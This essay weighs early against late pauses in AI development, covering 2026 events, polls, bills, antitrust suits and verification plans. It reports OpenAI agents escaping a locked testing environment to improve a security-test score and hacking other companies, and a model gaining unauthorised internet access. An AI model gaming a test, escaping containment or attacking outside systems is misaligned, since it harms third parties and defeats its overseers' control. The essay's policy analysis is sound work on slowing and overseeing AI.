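The chance of winning a pause can matter as much as the safety work it adds. Suppose campaigners can win only one six-month pause, and a late month is worth three early ones. If the full early delay lasts until the threshold, the early pause is the better goal only if it is more than three times as likely to happen. If catch-up later erases a quarter of the delay, the lost time comes out of the more valuable late months. Counting an early month as one unit of safety work, the early pause then adds 1.5 units, compared with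 18 for a late one, so it has to be more than 12 times as likely. If catch-up erases a third or more, the early pause adds no safety work on balance, and is the better goal only if it also makes a later pause more likely.

### Why a late pause might be harder to win

One forum post argues for pausing as soon as possible, on the grounds that a pause at human-level AI would be even harder to get because AI will by then be so valuable that companies will be very reluctant to stop and their lobbyists will fight any attempt to make them. Todd's figure for 2026 is that frontier companies' revenue grows eightfold a year, which means it doubles every four months. Companies could keep selling their existing models during a pause, but they would lose the growth that investors are counting on. Anthropic has filed for a stock-market listing, which would give many more people a financial reason to object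 to a pause.

According to the post, a late pause would also be harder to enforce. If one person with a good model can do AI research that once took a team of specialists, inspectors will struggle to find secret projects. This is less of a concern if research still needs a lot of chips, as most of the estimates of compute's importance suggest.

A company that saves its lead for a late pause also has to give up that lead when the time comes. According to the post, its leaders probably wouldn't judge the risk fairly. Stopping would certainly cost them money, while continuing might do no harm, so they would be tempted to believe that continuing was safe. *Pause For Thought*, an account of a 2023 debate about pausing AI, calls a short pause just before dangerous AI a "surgical pause". It says that OpenAI and an earlier incarnation of DeepMind had promised something similar, and describes some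 of these promises as more believable than others.

The post's last reason is that AI may have changed society so much by then that today's plans no longer make sense, though it adds that the change could help. Many people already dislike AI, and if it starts taking their jobs, their anger might outweigh the money. *The AGI awakeness valley of doom* describes the same route to a pause, in which distrust of AI grows until worries about work make AI a higher political priority. A pause that came about this way might protect jobs without restricting AI research inside companies, which is what matters most near the threshold.

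### What visible danger changed between 2023 and 2026

The opposing view is that people will support a slowdown once they have seen clear evidence of danger. A participant in another forum discussion concluded that a later slowdown is both more valuable and easier to achieve, so campaigners should concentrate on that. Events since 2023 mostly support the claim that people become willing to act after seeing such evidence, but most have been willing to give up little.

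Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause. Thousands of people signed it, but no major AI company paused. Agreeing might not have delayed them much, because most participants in the later debate thought that companies would need more than six months to prepare their next big training run anyway. The debate's organisers couldn't find anyone to argue for the letter's proposal. According to *Pause For Thought*, the proposal was a compromise that people signed to show support for something else.

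In 2026 the warnings came from AI companies themselves. In June, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, about AI's growing role in AI research. On 21 July, OpenAI revealed that its agents, trying to get a better score on a security test, had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that this shook even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive and a leading supporter of fast progress. Altman said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training.

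A week later, employees of the leading companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, warning that some companies might be close to fully automating AI research (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #78*). The letter had over 1,200 signatures the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) and 1,324 by early August, including that of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (Willison, 2026).

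OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' letter, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing AI progress. This was easier than endorsing the 2023 letter, because the new letter neither asked anyone to slow down yet nor set a date for doing so.

OpenAI has paused some of its work twice. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. From 20 September to 1 October it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

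OpenAI bore the cost of these pauses itself. The August and September pauses lasted less than four weeks in total, and the first covered only part of its training. They show that a leading company can pause without a law or agreement requiring it when something goes wrong, at least if it can fix the problem quickly. A pause to solve alignment would be much harder for a company to accept, because nobody would know when the work would be finished.

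The incidents also changed what company leaders were willing to say. In September Amodei said he wanted slower progress because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. Anthropic's postponed training run and its waiting period followed in November.

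People in the industry became more willing to slow down as the danger became more visible, but this may have happened very late. If AI can automate its own research in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, governments had perhaps about a year after the July breach to develop a response.

Relying on another incident is risky for the same reason. Suppose incidents serious enough to move a government happen at random, once a year on average, and the government then needs three months to impose a pause. The chance that such an incident comes early enough is 83 per cent if the threshold is two years away, but only 22 per cent if it is six months away. Incidents will probably become more common as AI improves, which would raise the second figure, but a more capable system may also do far more damage before anyone stops it.

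Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, thinks many scenarios now require a pause or aggressive pacing within 6 to 12 months. He recommends lobbying AI companies and the state of California directly. He would lobby the federal government for a pause if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face breach happened within six months. If he is right, even the events of summer 2026 were not alarming enough to make lobbying the federal government for a pause worthwhile.

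### Voters, Congress and the courts

The American public already favours slower AI development. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64 per cent of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and only 8 per cent said too slowly. Our World in Data cites a Quinnipiac poll from September in which 73 per cent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

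These polls suggest that a politician could support a slowdown without losing many votes. They don't show how many people would change their vote over the issue, or how many would still support a pause if it made them poorer. They also provide little evidence about when people would want a pause, since someone who thinks AI is moving too fast might want a six-month pause now, a permanent ban or just stricter rules.

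The most ambitious bill so far is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. *Reason* magazine argues that it would criminalise some of today's AI. The bill has not become law. If it passed, AI companies and their customers would bear much of the cost. In November, Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress.

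That narrower ban might be easier to pass, and it would restrict the research most likely to cause a fast takeoff. The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee of both houses to deal with automated AI research. A committee could give Congress more expertise, but Congress would still have to write and pass a law, probably while takeoff was beginning.

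The White House had little enthusiasm for slowing AI development in September. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Leicht says that President Trump wasn't interested and that Congress was unlikely to act in time. China's foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering". Singer thinks China's position could change if its own models start to show signs of catastrophic risk.

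Governments have since taken small steps. Amodei notes that the White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and that its Accord on Super Intelligence supports measures similar to his proposal to have outside evaluators work inside AI companies. These measures don't slow AI progress, but governments would need something like them to enforce a slowdown later.

Companies could agree to slow down without a law, but competitors who agree to limit output risk breaking antitrust law. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one.

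The lawsuit could discourage companies from coordinating even if it fails. Leicht adds that some people think the president could use antitrust law to stop such coordination. In November most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption, though they welcomed guidance from regulators. Companies could sort out these legal questions during a long early stage. In the last few months before the threshold, a dispute over whether they may talk to each other could use up the time they wanted for a pause.

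A single company can stop without an agreement, but its rivals then gain on it. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely despite the alarm. Leicht points out that not every frontier company supports a slowdown, and that if even one major developer carries on, the world could face almost as much risk as it would without one.

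### Whether asking early uses up support

Campaigning for an early pause might make a later one more likely by getting people used to the idea, or less likely if the warnings come to look like false alarms. Zach Stein-Perlman raises this question in *Slowing AI* and thinks that buying time now and buying time later mostly don't trade off. This is plausible for much of the work involved, because a politician who learns about AI risk in 2026 will still know about it in 2027, and inspectors can reuse their skills.

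*How to think about slowing AI* notes that some kinds of slowing make similar slowing later more likely, while others make it less likely. It describes a uniform slowdown of all dangerous AI as great, with hardly any downside, but says it would be bad for a leading, safety-conscious company to slow down alone now. One forum commenter fears that a partly successful campaign for a slowdown could do harm if the slowdown ends too soon, is easy to evade or restrains only the more careful developers.

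A pause that achieves nothing could also discredit the idea of pausing, a concern that both Bostrom and the Planned Obsolescence post raise. After six months without a catastrophe, most voters could not tell whether the pause had prevented one or there had never been any danger. A pause is less likely to disappoint if people can check whether it achieved its purpose, such as setting up inspections or testing a halt procedure.

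Most campaigns for a pause fail, so the effects of failure may matter more than the effects of success. Suppose a campaign for a six-month early pause has a 10 per cent chance of succeeding. In the running example, that pause would lose 3 units of safety work. If it also raised the chance of a late pause by 40 percentage points, which is worth 7.2 units, success would be worth a net 4.2 units and would add 0.42 to the campaign's expected value. A failed campaign would cancel that benefit if it lowered the chance of a late pause by just 2.6 points, and would double it if it raised the chance by the same amount.

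The failure of the 2023 letter doesn't seem to have done much lasting damage. Three years later, more than a thousand people inside the industry signed a letter of their own, and the heads of companies that had ignored the first one were asking for slower progress. Before 2023, even people worried about extinction tended to dismiss the idea of slowing AI down, according to AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*. Early advocacy also reached Vice President JD Vance, who read *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the AI Futures Project, according to Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026).

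But the breach and the faster pace of research could explain most of the change in 2026, even without the 2023 campaign. The first letter may also have made its supporters somewhat less credible. Amodei now wants to slow down, but still says a pause made little sense in 2023. At most, the letter's history shows that a failed request for a pause needn't ruin a later one. It doesn't show what happens after an actual pause that people regard as a waste of time.

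An early pause could also last longer than intended. One participant in the 2023 debate warned that a temporary pause might become permanent because developers may never be able to prove that a new system is safe. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear energy, which became part of a plan to abandon it. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests above ground became a treaty ban five years later. But scientists lifted other moratoria quickly, including the one on recombinant DNA.

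The same participant put the chance of open-ended legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years at between 10 and 50 per cent. They think such a ban would be harmful, partly because enforcing it might eventually require a global police state. *Pause For Thought* treats a world dictatorship as less of a concern, since the usual problem with global treaties is that countries don't sign them or they don't work. People who think alignment will take decades might welcome a pause that was hard to end. But the fear of a permanent ban would still be a problem for them if it made others refuse to support any pause.

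### Preparing to slow down later

Some people who disagree about when to slow down agree that governments should be able to do it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues for creating the option to restrain AI development in case stronger evidence of danger appears. It says that people who accept that survival might require restraint, but reject it anyway, are in effect planning "to die" if restraint proves necessary.

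Fist and Khan, of the Institute for Progress think tank, make a more cautious version of this argument in an essay written after the employees' letter. They call slowing AI a drastic step because it could delay new medicines and other benefits, and they are unsure how much automation will speed up research. But they think the risks are plausible enough to justify "low-regret" measures, which would do little harm if the danger turned out to be small.

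They also worry that unprepared governments might rush through badly designed laws if AI research suddenly sped up and people became frightened. Their example is a proposed ban on AI data centres, which would slow AI research but also take away computing power that people could use to develop medicines or improve defences.

Fist and Khan propose a version of pacing in which the government would first identify which automated research is likely to be severely dangerous and set thresholds for it. The government would then encourage companies to move resources from that research to safety, defences against cyber and biological attacks, and useful products. Fist and Khan think agreed thresholds could bring opposing camps together. Someone who doubts that AI will ever progress dangerously fast loses little by agreeing to a rule that applies only if it does.

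The Institute proposes 23 measures to prepare for this. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, says they would give governments more options. Their aims include making automated AI research more transparent, giving the government more expertise, developing technology to verify what companies are doing, and preparing for international cooperation. Another aim is to extend the US lead over China to allow more time to manage the risks. A reader objected that extending the lead might mean speeding up the research that the Institute wants to be able to slow down. Protecting American models from theft and copying would avoid much of this problem.

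Verification may be the most useful thing to prepare early. Companies and governments won't trust each other's promises to slow down without a way to check them, and Singer warns that the science of verification is still at an early stage. Leicht adds that the industry first has to agree on what counts as a slower pace, which might mean limiting capability, compute or the share of resources that goes into new systems, and then decide who checks. The government has to remove legal barriers and make the rules binding on companies that refuse.

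Some of this work would help whether the slowdown came early or late. Dean and Larsen argue that nearly every approach to pacing would benefit from verified disclosures of how companies use their compute. Lifland sees Anthropic's 14-day waiting period partly as practice, since a company that has used the procedure should find it easier to extend. These preparations need much less political support than a pause because they don't require anyone to stop working.

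But preparation takes time, and there may be less of it than Fist and Khan assumed. They cite a METR forecast that AI will have automated over 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. If full automation comes in 2027 instead, a government that spends two years building an excellent inspection system will finish too late.

Lifland and colleagues argue that the US government could already make companies slow down with almost no further preparation. Preparation would make the slowdown more effective and less costly, but they don't see it as a reason to wait. Mowshowitz, however, expects in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that without groundwork, governments and companies will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods. Both could be right, because a government could easily order a crude slowdown but might struggle to keep it in force.

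### Pausing now or choosing a slower pace

The AI Futures Project's plan to pause as soon as possible and then negotiate with China has a political advantage over a perfectly timed late pause, because nobody has to recognise the right moment or keep a promise once doing so means giving up a lot. But China has already dismissed much milder proposals, and the US government would have to accept the drawbacks of pausing before knowing whether its offer would work.

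The Future of Life Institute also wants immediate action. In *We must pressure AI companies*, its policy director, Brakel (2026), responded to a joint statement by heads of state in September by demanding immediate limits on using AI to improve AI. This demand is narrower than the six-month pause the organisation requested in 2023 and targets the research that could bring on takeoff.

Leicht opposes a full pause because he thinks stopping AI and resuming later "in a worse position" would be a blunder. In March 2026 he called pausing AI "bad policy and worse politics" in his newsletter, *Threading the Needle*. He is more sympathetic to pacing, since governments could speed up again if they felt safe. Pacing might even appeal to people who want AI to advance quickly, because going a little slower could prevent a panic in which a government takes over the industry.

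Amodei hopes to make pacing acceptable by showing that a company can do it without losing its business. He calls this a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a safer practice and others copy it to attract staff and customers. He also wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, and that let the government block dangerous training or releases. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely.

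Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to do the same. He considers even the best current safety practices woefully inadequate, so getting everyone to adopt them wouldn't be enough. Amodei's position also requires the public to trust that a company will recognise when it should stop, even though that is when it would have the most to lose by stopping. Outside evaluators and a government with the power to intervene would reduce that problem if they were in place in time.

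Leicht mainly objects that nobody knows what pacing means in practice. Limits on compute are easy to measure and agree on, but he thinks they are fairly easy to game. He proposes using three mechanisms in sequence: compute limits, safety tests that companies must pass before continuing, and limits on how fast capabilities may advance. This could make pacing more durable, but a government would have to build all three mechanisms and persuade companies to accept them.

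He expects politicians to act before the details are worked out. In September he thought Congress would probably be too slow, but by November he believed both Congress and the executive branch could be willing to restrain AI "very soon", with or without a deal with China. He doubts they will accept complicated plans to automate some research and slow down at exactly the right moment. If nobody offers them a workable method, he expects them to shut down a company or two, ban new models, or order companies to use all their compute to serve customers.

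Leicht sees that last measure as a crude reaction to a lack of preparation, but Lifland and colleagues suggest almost exactly the same thing as a first step, a stopgap until the government can introduce rules that allow training to resume. Whether the measure led to a lasting slowdown would depend on how soon those rules were ready and whether the public still supported it once the immediate fear had passed.
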